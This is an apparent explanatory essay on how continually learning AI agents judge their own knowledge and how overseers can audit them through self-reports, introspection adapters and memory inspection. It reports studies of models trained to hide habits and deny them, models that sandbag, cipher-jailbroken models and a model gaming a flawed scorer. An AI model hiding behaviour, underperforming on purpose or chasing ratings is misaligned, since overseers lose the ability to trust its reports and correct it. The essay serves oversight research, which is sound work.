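The electronics shop can find out how much its agent's notes help by running the agent without them, but it would be quicker if the agent could identify the tickets it handles badly. The agent also has to judge what it doesn't know in order to choose what to learn next. An agent that is wrongly confident about the warranty rules won't look them up, ask a manager or save a note about them.

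Psychologists call this ability metacognition. In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described it as two levels of mental activity. The lower level does the work, such as memorising French words. The upper level keeps track of how the work is going, which is called monitoring, and changes it, which is called control. A student who senses that she has forgotten the word for "spoon" is monitoring, and if she then practises that word instead of the ones she knows, she is exercising control. Monitoring and control can fail separately. For example, a support agent might register that it is unsure about a warranty claim and still answer without looking anything up.

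Monitoring is also separate from skill at the task. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark built on Nelson and Narens's scheme, points out that a model with fewer correct answers is often more useful if it flags its errors accurately.

### Whether the agent must run its own learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, apply metacognition to learning itself. They divide metacognitive learning into knowledge, planning and evaluation. Knowledge covers what the agent can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning work. Planning means deciding what to learn next and how. Evaluation means checking whether the learning helped and adjusting later plans. Their example is an athlete with good endurance and poor agility who takes up a new sport. She plans drills from basic to complex, tracks how many of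 her passes succeed, and looks for a coach when practice alone stops helping.

In most AI systems, people make these decisions in advance. Cursor's engineers, for instance, decide what earns Composer a reward, when it trains and which tests it has to pass. Liu and van der Schaar call such a loop extrinsic. A loop is intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions while it learns, even if people built the agent and told it to reflect. Many systems fall in between. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a library of skills written as code and chooses its next task based on what it can already do. It did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum, but the way it learned each skill never changed.

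Liu and van der Schaar expect extrinsic loops to fail in two situations. The agent may move to work that the loop doesn't suit, as when a method that trains on correct answers is applied to a task with no answer key. The agent's abilities may also change in ways that make the loop less effective. For example, a model that gets better at producing solutions than at checking them gains less and less from training on the solutions it has approved. Both problems are real, but the case that intrinsic loops do better rests on a few case studies, and Liu and van der Schaar concede that it needs systematic testing.

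*FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a test. One agent had to improve another agent's prompts, skills and procedures while all weights stayed fixed. People set the goal, scoring and resource limits, and the improving agent chose which tasks to test, how often to repeat a test and when to stop. With short, hand-written instructions, this freedom raised scores on new tasks by an average of only 0.6 points across four benchmarks. The researchers then had an agent revise the instructions by running whole improvement campaigns and comparing the resulting agents. The revised instructions added another 6.9 points.

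The full system also did well against methods that people had designed. On tasks with simulated bank customers, its best agent succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% before any improvement and 36.8% for the best rival. But a fixed loop called GEPA did better on command-line tasks, with 84.7% to the full system's 82.5%. In Kong and colleagues' comparison, the rival system from *Hyperagents* (2026), which can rewrite its own improvement procedure, beat the fixed loops clearly on a set of puzzle games but only barely on the bank tasks. The full system's bank result comes from one search and 29 test tasks, and the methods had different budgets, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

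The word "require" therefore seems too strong. Both fixed loops in the comparison improved the agent on every benchmark, though only slightly on some. Autonomy alone achieved little, and it helped only when the model was capable enough. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the process, the bank agent did no better than before.

Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing control, because an agent with full control could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent that shares control in a way that also tests self-knowledge. The model proposes one limited change to the agent and predicts which failures the change will correct. Software that stays fixed then tests the change, compares the predictions with the results, and uses a version less often if its predictions keep turning out wrong.

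### Five tiers of autonomy

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* ranks agents by how much of their learning they direct. Each tier includes the abilities of the tiers before it. The shop examples are invented.

| Tier | What the agent decides | At the electronics shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing about its learning; preset rules govern what it learns from, when it updates and what it keeps | Software saves a summary of every conversation |
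| 2 | What to learn, keep and revise within a given family of tasks | The agent chooses which tickets deserve a note and corrects old notes |
| 3 | How to learn in an unfamiliar field, without a new procedure from people | Moved to stock control, the agent works out how to learn the job |
| 4 | How to investigate a research problem that someone gives it | Asked why returns are rising, it designs and runs its own experiments |
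| 5 | Which research problems to pursue | It decides that damage in transit is worth investigating |

The CLE Team places Claude Cowork and Codex at tier 1, with signs of tier 2. Kong and colleagues' results provide some evidence of tier 3. Instructions that an agent had refined on the bank tasks raised scores on grid puzzles from 56.5% to 64.3% but lowered scores on command-line tasks from 81.4% to 76.5%.

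The tiers describe who makes the decisions. An agent that chooses its own notes can choose badly, so accurate self-knowledge is more important at higher tiers. Being at a higher tier does not guarantee that an agent has it.

### Four kinds of recorded knowledge

Agents often make bad choices about what to remember. In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) took the memories that four existing systems had built up, split them into single claims, and removed one claim at a time. They counted a claim as harmful if the agent did significantly worse on later tasks with it than without it. About 12% to 33% of the claims were harmful, depending on the system and the task. Some were out of date, and others relied on information that the agent no longer had when it used them.

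Their own system, RIKA, sorts what it records into four kinds of knowledge, an idea it takes from educational psychology. Their examples come from an agent that answers questions about a database:

- Factual knowledge is about particular things, such as that one table stores times in milliseconds.
- Conceptual knowledge connects facts, such as that different tables store times in different formats.
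- Procedural knowledge gives a method, such as how to filter products by category.
- Metacognitive knowledge covers when to use or revise a method. If a category filter gives strange results, for example, the agent should check the category's level before rewriting the query.

RIKA also controls which claims the agent can read. The agent can use a claim immediately if the environment has directly confirmed it. It can use a generalisation only once supporting observations outnumber opposing ones by three, and RIKA can withdraw the generalisation later. At the shop, the agent would be able to use "this parcel arrived damaged" immediately, but "this courier damages parcels" only after enough supporting observations.

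On Continual Learning Bench, RIKA had the highest overall score with each of four models. With GPT-5.4 it scored 0.232, compared with 0.183 for an agent that read its full past record. It came first in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task, so simpler methods often won on individual tasks.

The metacognitive entries helped modestly. Removing them lowered the score on the database task from 0.281 to 0.274, while removing the factual entries lowered it to 0.253. The metacognitive entries are also closer to advice about methods than to knowledge of the agent's own abilities. Accepting every claim immediately lowered the score further, to 0.225. But evidence can establish only that a claim is true. "Customers who get instant refunds leave good ratings" would soon gather enough support to enter the shop agent's memory.

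### Measuring self-knowledge

Suppose the support agent attaches a confidence to each of 100 replies, and staff check them all.

| Stated confidence | Replies | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50 | 40 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. This agent is right 80% of the time when it claims 90%, and 40% of the time when it claims 60%. Its expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of replies:

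(50/100) × |90 − 80| + (50/100) × |60 − 40| = 15 points

A manager who wants to know which replies to check needs something else, namely whether the agent is more confident when it is right. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct reply has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Of the 60 correct replies, 40 have the higher confidence, as do 10 of the 40 wrong ones:

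AUC = (40/60 × 30/40) + ½ × (40/60 × 10/40 + 20/60 × 30/40) = 0.71

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An agent that said 60% every time would be perfectly calibrated on these tickets, since 60 of the 100 replies are correct, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it would not help the manager tell correct replies from wrong ones. Overconfidence is a less serious problem, because the shop can learn to read "90%" as 80%. The agents in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) were consistently overconfident, but their stated confidence was still useful for ranking cases.

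The result also depends on how the tester measures confidence. A tester can ask the model for a percentage, read the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answer repeats. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and word probabilities don't measure the same thing. The paper also reports that training on human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because this training tends to favour confident replies. Star ratings could have the same effect on the shop's agent.

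### How well models judge themselves

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

In another experiment, the researchers offered models nine contracts in a row. Success on a contract earned $1 and failure cost $1. They chose the tasks so that a model could do half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing.

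Experience within a task helped less. On 499 longer programming tasks, the models estimated their chances of success after every step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose gradually on tasks they eventually failed. The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are about a year old, so current agents may do better.

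A model can predict better than chance whether it will answer correctly without knowing anything about itself, because some questions are hard for every model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. After the researchers adjusted for overall ability, a difference in confidence between two models barely predicted which would do better. Mathematics seemed to be an exception until the researchers found that some models were solving the problem before reporting their confidence.

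A general sense of difficulty may be enough for a newly released model, but agents that keep learning come to differ. If the electronics shop's copy has learned to diagnose faulty chargers and the flower shop's copy hasn't, their confidence about chargers should differ too.

Training can improve a model's ability to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten small models to predict whether they would get multiple-choice questions right. On topics they hadn't trained on, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of the rise may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence. They asked the untrained models to state it as a number but read it from the trained models' internal activations.

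On questions similar to the training material, the trained models' confidence followed their accuracy. On less similar questions, it followed consistency, meaning how firmly the model settled on one answer, right or wrong. Confidence was therefore often far too high on questions that a model consistently got wrong. This is a serious weakness in an agent that may have learned a false lesson. If the support agent has learned to treat every charger as refundable, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and a confidence score that follows consistency will be high.

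### What further learning does to confidence

An agent's confidence should change when its knowledge does. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens across successive checkpoints of three open models. Its "contrast set" consists of trivia questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong.

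One control reused an old checkpoint's confidence scores for newer checkpoints. Across all the questions, the AUC was still above 0.8, because common facts stay easy, but on the contrast set it was exactly 0.5. Confidence scores can therefore do well on an ordinary calibration test even if they reflect nothing the model has learned since they were computed.

Counting how often a model repeats its answer worked better. For one model on quiz questions, this method had an AUC of 0.886, nearly the same as the 0.890 from an estimator trained on the newer checkpoints. On the contrast set the gap was wider, at 0.760 and 0.825. A separate model that judged the answers did well at first but fell behind when the models it judged had more knowledge than it had. At each monthly retraining, the shop's supplier could build a contrast set from the tickets on which the old and new versions differ, and check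 whether confidence moved in the right direction.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence less reliable before it noticeably affects accuracy. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) had models give a set of possible answers to each question, with a cut-off chosen so that the set should include the correct answer 90% of the time. They then fine-tuned the models on one task after another without changing the cut-off. In the worst case, the share of sets containing the correct answer fell from 92% to 61%, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. On average, that share fell by 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. Some of the smaller models were close to guessing at the start, so they had little accuracy to lose.

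Replaying old examples kept the loss of accuracy to 1.7 points in one sequence of tasks, but the sets still lost 22.8 points. The researchers got much better results with an easy remedy. They kept 200 examples of each task out of training and used them to reset that task's cut-off after every update, which reduced the loss from 33.1 points to 1.8.

Training on familiar material may be one cause of overconfidence. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that when a model trained mostly on things it already knew, its accuracy levelled off after 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. A supplier that retrains its agent every month on routine tickets would be training it this way. A gentler training method can reduce the problem. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, for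 which lower is better. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the score by 14.7 points and the gentler method raised it by 9.1.

How well an agent with written memory judges depends largely on what it reads first. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) asked models which of two proposed changes to a machine-learning program would help more. Early in a project, the models were right in 82.8% of the cases where they gave a firm verdict. After three or more successful changes, they were right in only 56.9%, although they gave firm verdicts more often. Later choices may simply be harder, but showing the models the full history raised the figure to 70.8%, and showing them only the most similar past attempts and their outcomes raised it to 83.5%. Adding recorded reasons for the failures lowered it to 80.6%.

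### Using self-knowledge and stating it

An agent may use accurate information about itself even if it is unable or not inclined to put that information into words. This matters for explainability, the extent to which people can find out why a system behaves as it does. An overseer who relies on what the agent says will miss anything that affects only its choices.

One game in Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) let models choose whether to answer a question or delegate it. Most models' choices depended partly on their own uncertainty, which had been measured earlier from their word probabilities or their mistakes. This held even after controlling for superficial features of the question. Models did worse when they had to describe themselves. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), they were poor at predicting whether they would refuse a request or find a question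 difficult. When asked to write a question they would probably get wrong, nearly all of them wrote factual questions they clearly knew the answer to.

Those were different tests, so they don't prove that one model can use information it can't state. Moran and Whiting found a gap within single models by studying the text in which a model reasoned about its confidence. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple statistical formula based on surface features of this text predicted success better than the typical model's own yes-or-no answer, so the text contained useful information that the answer didn't reflect.

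The contract experiment is harder to interpret. With experience, many models turned down far more contracts, while their stated confidence fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion, since a small drop in confidence can be enough to make a strongly loss-averse agent refuse an even bet. Another possibility is that the lesson affected the models' choices more than what they said about their confidence.

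Training can affect what an agent tends to say. If customers give more stars for confident replies, the support agent may learn to sound sure even about tickets it would rather pass on. But *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that rewarding models for accurate self-assessment made their expressions of uncertainty more faithful and more helpful.

The shop can compare what the agent says about its limits with its choices. It could let the agent hand tickets to staff, then have a copy of the agent answer a random sample of those tickets without sending the replies. If the copy gets many more of them wrong than the agent does on the tickets it keeps, the agent's choices reflect knowledge of its limits, regardless of what it tells a manager. The comparison works only if the agent can't raise its score by handing difficult tickets to staff.

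## Asking a model what its training taught it

When the supplier retrains the support agent, the shop's manager can't read the changes to its weights but can ask the agent what it learned. A self-report is a model's own description of what it knows, does or has learned. Accurate self-reports would be the easiest way to find out what an update did.

### Plain questions

Asking a model directly what it has learned sometimes works. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing gambles over guaranteed payments. The training didn't name the behaviour or include any self-descriptions, but some of the models could still say what they had learned to do when asked about themselves. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness.

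*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to take risky bets and another to write insecure code. Others played a game where they had to get a person to say a secret word without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The models described themselves correctly in all answers about risk, 82% of answers about code, and 72% and 68% of answers about the two secret words.

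A single rank-1 adapter in one layer worked nearly as well, and so did adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. This suggests that the model may not need separate knowledge of itself to describe its behaviour, since training that pushes its activations towards "risk" could make it both choose gambles and answer "risk" to a one-word question. The push for risk was also unrelated to the push for insecure code. When the researchers tested each behaviour using the push for the other, only 10–22% of answers showed self-awareness. A model that correctly describes its attitude to risk may therefore still be wrong about its code.

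These questions also named the subject. A manager who doesn't know what the agent learned has to ask a more general question, which works much less well. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, whenever a message began with a secret code. When they left out the code and asked one of the models what topic it had been trained on, its answers averaged 1.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

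Models can also learn not to admit their habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B to test methods of finding hidden behaviour. Each version has one of 14 habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the habit from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Many admitted it when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. After that, they rarely admitted the habit but still had it.

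The versions trained on conversations admitted less than those trained on documents, and the support agent learns from conversations. The shop wouldn't deliberately train its agent to hide anything, but star ratings that favour confident replies could have some of the same effect.

A model's skill at one kind of self-report is weak evidence of its skill at another. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that can't be derived from its training data alone. It reports evidence of this in the leading models of the time, but they struggled to predict their own behaviour in long tasks such as writing a story, and training them to introspect didn't help with related tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also concludes that leading models have some privileged access to their own behaviour, and that this skill doesn't carry over easily from task to task.

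### Current states and lasting tendencies

To show that a model's self-report depends on its internal state, a researcher has to change that state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations as it prepared to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing the concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

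At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. Injecting the same patterns didn't produce more yeses to unrelated questions, so the injections weren't just making the models more inclined to say yes. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

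Most attempts failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which dates from 2025, were the most capable models in the study and did best, so newer models may do better.

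Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate and must depend on that state. That dependence must be internal, so a model that learns about itself by reading its earlier replies doesn't qualify. The model must also represent that it is in that state; it isn't enough for the state to make a certain word more likely. His experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition, and one-word answers about risk provide even less.

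An overseer can use a less strict standard than Lindsey's test. If the support agent reads its old conversations and concludes that it grants too many refunds, it fails that test but still tells the manager something useful.

Even a model that passed the test every time might not be able to say what an update had taught it. The test uses an injected concept that is present while the model answers, whereas a readiness to give refunds is a lasting tendency that shows up across many conversations. The agent may not be thinking about refunds when the manager asks what it has learned, and it has no earlier version of itself to compare with.

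### How introspection adapters work

Researchers can train a model to report its tendencies. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this in three steps:

1. They made 682 altered copies of a model, each with an adapter that gave it known behaviour. One copy mentioned tidal pools in any context, for example, and another played down fire risks.
2. They trained a single further adapter, the introspection adapter, to make every copy describe its own behaviour when asked.
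3. They attached this adapter to copies it had never met, with behaviours it had never seen, and asked the same sort of questions.

The second step minimises this loss:

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x; M + Δ_i + A)

M is the original model, Δ_i is the adapter that gives copy number i its behaviour, and A is the introspection adapter, the only part this training changes. The letter x stands for a question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y for the correct description. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that a copy with A attached gives the correct description, averaged over all copies and questions. For a single-word description, the loss would be 0.69 if p were 0.5 and 4.6 if p were 0.01.

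Different copies get similar questions but need different answers, so A can't succeed by learning one reply. It has to use whatever Δ_i changed in the model. If those changes provide little information, A's best guess is a behaviour that was common in training, which may be why these adapters often report behaviours the model doesn't have.

Shenoy and colleagues added a second round of training to reduce such inventions. They held back some of the copies, had the adapter describe them, and asked another model to score each description from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower.

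The basic method comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained an adapter on 4,660 copies with hidden topics and tested it on 100 others. The adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 on the model whose plain answers had averaged 1.21, but it was nearly useless outside its own task. On copies that had learned a news story, it scored 1.25, while an adapter trained on news stories scored 4.22. Shenoy and colleagues used larger models, a much wider range of behaviours and the extra round of training, and they consider the larger models the most important change.

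The adapter seems mostly to bring out information the model already has. In a model with 14 billion weights, a rank-1 introspection adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. An adapter that small can't teach the model much about hundreds of behaviours.

### What the adapters found

On AuditBench, an investigating agent questions a model with the help of a tool, then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden habit. It succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool for examining the model's internals.

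The lead over other tools may be smaller than that. The current version of *AuditBench* reports a 58.0% success rate with a tool that needs no access to the model's weights, though the two percentages may not be directly comparable. With this tool, another model writes many varied openings, the tested model continues them as plain text, and the investigator reads the results. An agent with only an ordinary chat window succeeded 35.5% of the time.

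A harder test used nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The models behaved normally in plain text, and someone who read their training data or chatted with them might notice nothing. Software condensed the adapter's many answers into five guesses per model. The guesses included this behavior of answering harmful cipher requests in 57.8% of runs on average, and in at least one of five runs for seven of the nine models.

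The ciphers never appeared in the adapter's reports. In one successful run, the first guess was that the model played down medical emergencies, which was a common false report. The second guess, that the model followed instructions without questioning their ethics, was correct.

One model had learned 52 habits, all aimed at getting high scores from a flawed automatic scorer. It reported 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, including one it had picked up without direct training. But it never reported that it was trying to get high scores.

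An agent trained on star ratings might similarly report that it refunds quickly, waives deadlines and apologises a lot, but not that it does these things to get high ratings. Without knowing that, the manager could correct each habit and still be surprised by the next one.

### False alarms and the size of the model

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. Shenoy and colleagues tried an introspection adapter on two sandbagging models from an earlier study, in which none of ten detection methods reliably identified such models. Some form of sandbagging was described in 33.0% of the adapter's answers about these two models, compared with 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models, which don't sandbag.

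A single claim of this kind is therefore weak evidence. If one model in twenty sandbags, a claim with these error rates raises the chance that a given model does so from 5% to about 10%. Asking hundreds of times gives a more precise rate of such claims for that model, but the overseer also needs to know how much the rate varies among harmless models. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models of the right type to compare with. The adapter also often got the details wrong, naming passwords and subjects like those in its training examples, which didn't match what the two models did.

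False alarms are especially common when the adapter is attached to the original model, which has no added behaviour to report. Training the adapter on more harmless copies might reduce false alarms, but it can also reduce correct reports. In one comparison, adding a category of harmless copies lowered the rate of correct reports about AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues think this happened because the adapter had learned that most models are harmless.

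More specific questions may help. A version of the adapter that was also trained on yes-or-no questions was over 90% accurate at detecting whether a model had the behaviour described in the question. The shop could use such an adapter to ask whether the agent refunds chargers without a receipt, but the shop would have to think of that question first.

Larger models give better reports, but only with an adapter. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. The largest model in the study has 70 billion weights, and the strongest agents probably use much larger models, so the method might work better on them than these results suggest.

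Training on more categories of behaviour also helped, up to a point. The 14-billion-weight model described 20.5% of new behaviours from familiar categories when trained on one category, and 64.4% when trained on seven. On AuditBench, which includes unfamiliar categories, its score rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. A supplier can train the adapter to find the faults it expects, but the adapter will be much worse at finding faults nobody anticipated.

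### Changes nobody planned

In most of these tests, researchers trained a chosen behaviour into the model, but the support agent's faults are more likely to be side effects. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether introspection adapters can report side effects too, in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*.

They downloaded 213 adapters that people had published for two open models, for purposes such as medical questions, translation and programming. To find out what each had done to the model's safety, they put 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to the original and the altered model. A judge scored each reply from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. The change in a category is:

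change = average score of the altered model − average score of the original

A positive number means the altered model had become riskier. The researchers counted anything between −0.08 and 0.08 as unchanged. On average, the altered models had become riskier in many categories but less risky on copyright requests, though individual models varied widely.

They then trained introspection adapters to say whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. They also designed a new adapter, DAIA, which, unlike a standard introspection adapter, takes in the original model's computation and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs. The table shows how often each type of adapter answered correctly for models it hadn't trained on, compared with always guessing the most common answer in the training data.

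| Categories | Model | Fixed guess | Standard adapter | DAIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen in training | Qwen3-14B | 64.6% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Seen in training | Gemma 3 12B | 53.7% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| New | Qwen3-14B | 48.4% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| New | Gemma 3 12B | 51.0% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter beat the fixed guess in only one of the four rows. DAIA beat the fixed guess in all four, but by less than a point on Gemma with new categories. The comparison is a little unfair to the adapters, because a fixed guess is always wrong on the exceptions. On a measure that weights safer, riskier and unchanged equally, DAIA scored 43.5 on Qwen with new categories, compared with 21.7 for the fixed guess.

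These results rest on only 12 test models for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. Researchers had built some of the 213 adapters to misbehave, so not every change was an accident. A simple external classifier that reads the model's activations did about as well overall as the adapters.

A model with an introspection adapter can also write a report of a few hundred words, which a classifier can't. Yoshida and colleagues had a judge compare these reports with ten reference reports based on the model's actual replies. In every setting, the reports covered more of the real changes and contained fewer unsupported claims than those the same models wrote without an adapter. So the method works on unplanned changes, but not well enough to replace the 1,523 requests. A supplier with hundreds of versions could use it to decide which to test first.

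### Using an adapter on an agent that keeps learning

Suppose the supplier trains an introspection adapter for the model it first released, then attaches it to the agent after each monthly retraining. By the twelfth month, the agent's weights have moved further from the original than those of any copy used to train the adapter. Neither Shenoy and colleagues nor Yoshida and colleagues tested a long series of updates, so it is unknown how long the adapter would remain valid.

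Goel and colleagues trained their adapter on rank-1 changes, and it still worked well on changes of higher rank. When they had changed all the weights, as Cursor does with Composer, it worked well on one model and noticeably worse on another. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that an introspection adapter failed and investigates the training settings as a possible cause. The behaviours had come from rank-64 adapters on all but the last ten layers, whereas Shenoy and colleagues used rank-16 adapters on every layer.

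*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for models trained to explain their own behaviour. Their behaviour drifted during the training, and their explanations could change to match, even though the explanations they were trained on stayed the same. When the researchers trained adapters instead of all the weights, the explanations matched the changed behaviour only if the adapters' rank was high enough.

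The supplier could train a new introspection adapter on each new version of the agent, but the new adapter may be less likely to report habits the agent already has. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two hidden habits. The adapter reported them in 8% and 10% of answers when the model had them before the adapter was trained, compared with 22% and 26% when the model acquired them afterwards. If the agent learned in March to refund too easily, an adapter trained on the April version may therefore fail to report it. It seems better to keep the adapter trained on the original release for as long as it works, and to compare its reports with those of a newer one.

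The supplier can check whether the old adapter still works. Every few months, it could train a different harmless habit into each of ten copies of the current agent and count how many of the habits the adapter names. If the adapter named eight at release and names three now, its reports of what the agent has really learned are no longer very reliable. Building a replacement need not take as many copies as Shenoy and colleagues made, because their results on AuditBench were just as good when they used only 40% of the behaviours in each category.

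When an agent's lessons are held in memory and its weights haven't changed, Δ is zero. Attaching the adapter to the agent is then the same as attaching it to the original model, where the adapter tends to invent things. With the notes file loaded, the agent could describe the notes, but the manager can already read them. None of these studies tested whether an adapter can report what an agent would do because of its notes. An adapter could still help once the agent has been retrained and its weights reflect a note's influence.

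An agent's report that nothing is wrong is also hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of 100 updates teach the agent something harmful. The adapter reports 12 of the 20, but also wrongly flags 24 of the 80 harmless updates. Of the 64 updates with no report, 8 are harmful, so the absence of a report lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 12.5%. These numbers are invented, though a detection rate of 60% is close to the AuditBench result. That result may be too high, because the investigator in AuditBench always makes ten guesses and knows there is something to find.

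Some lessons, such as what triggers a behaviour, are particularly likely to go unreported. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the secret code that set off each hidden behaviour, but the adapters failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. The support agent might likewise report that it gives refunds without a receipt, without mentioning that it does so only for chargers.

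A report of a fault is more useful than silence because the shop can check it. If the agent says it waives the returns deadline, the supplier can send fifty late returns to both the current version and the previous one, and count how many each accepts.

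## Inspecting memories and weights for what has changed

An agent's statements about itself are easier to trust if someone can check them against what the agent has stored. Written notes are the best place to start, because a manager can read a note, delete it and see whether the agent behaves differently.

### Auditing the notes

Suppose the electronics shop saves a copy of its agent's notes file every night. Software that programmers use to compare versions of code can list every line the agent has added, changed or removed since release. Small changes can matter a lot. When the agent shortens the file, for example, "Refund chargers without a receipt until the recall ends" might become "Refund chargers without a receipt".

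The manager then traces each new line to the conversations behind it. This works only if the software records those conversations when the agent writes the note, so the shop has to set up that recording in advance. Suppose the line "Customers who get instant refunds leave good ratings" came from 14 conversations on one morning. Twelve ended in a refund and five stars, but nine of those twelve were about the recalled charger, so the agent had drawn a general rule mostly from one recall.

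The manager can test whether a note affects what the agent does by deleting it and running the same tickets again. Knowing where the note came from doesn't show this. In this invented example, 50 customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, and the agent answers each ticket four times because it picks its words partly at random.

| Notes the agent reads | Refunds granted in 200 runs |
| --- | --- |
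| The full file | 62 (31%) |
| The file without the refund note | 24 (12%) |
| The file without a note about a courier | 60 (30%) |
| The file with the refund note changed to "Customers who get quick replies leave good ratings" | 26 (13%) |
| No notes | 20 (10%) |

Deleting the refund note lowers the rate by 19 points. Even if all four answers to a ticket always came out the same, the standard error of that difference would be only about 8 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Deleting the courier note makes almost no difference, so the shorter file alone doesn't explain the drop. The rate also stays low with the edited note, which still mentions ratings, so the agent was responding to the advice about refunds and not merely to a reminder that customers rate it.

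### Where deletion tests fail

A file of ten thousand notes is too long to test line by line. If a single note causes the habit, the manager can find it in about 14 rounds by deleting half the file, checking whether the habit disappears, and repeating the test on whichever half contains the note. Another model can also read the whole file and flag suspicious entries. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that when an agent stores its lessons as text, such a filter can check what the agent has retained as well as what it was shown.

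Halving can fail when several notes teach a lesson together. None of these notes recommends refunds:

- "Ticket 381: refunded at once, closed in two minutes."
- "Ticket 402: asked for the receipt, customer left one star."
- "Long conversations lower the rating."
- "Head office reads the ratings every Friday."

Together, the four notes make a quick refund look attractive to the agent. Deleting one of them might lower the refund rate by a point or two, while deleting all four lowers it by 15 points. A file of only 40 notes contains 91,390 possible groups of four, so the manager can't test them all. Deleting notes by topic or by week is more practical. For instance, deleting every note about ratings would remove three of these four.

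Using the agent's real file in the test also matters. The LessWrong essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that testers may be able to build an artificial memory as large as a deployed agent's, but would find it much harder to imitate months of events that led to one another.

Some agents store memories only as vectors (lists of numbers), without the text. The manager can see that a memory has changed but can't read or reword it. If the memories are separate, the manager can still delete one and rerun the tickets. A memory module like the one in Titans blends everything into one set of weights, so it has no entries to delete.

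### Comparing the activity of two versions

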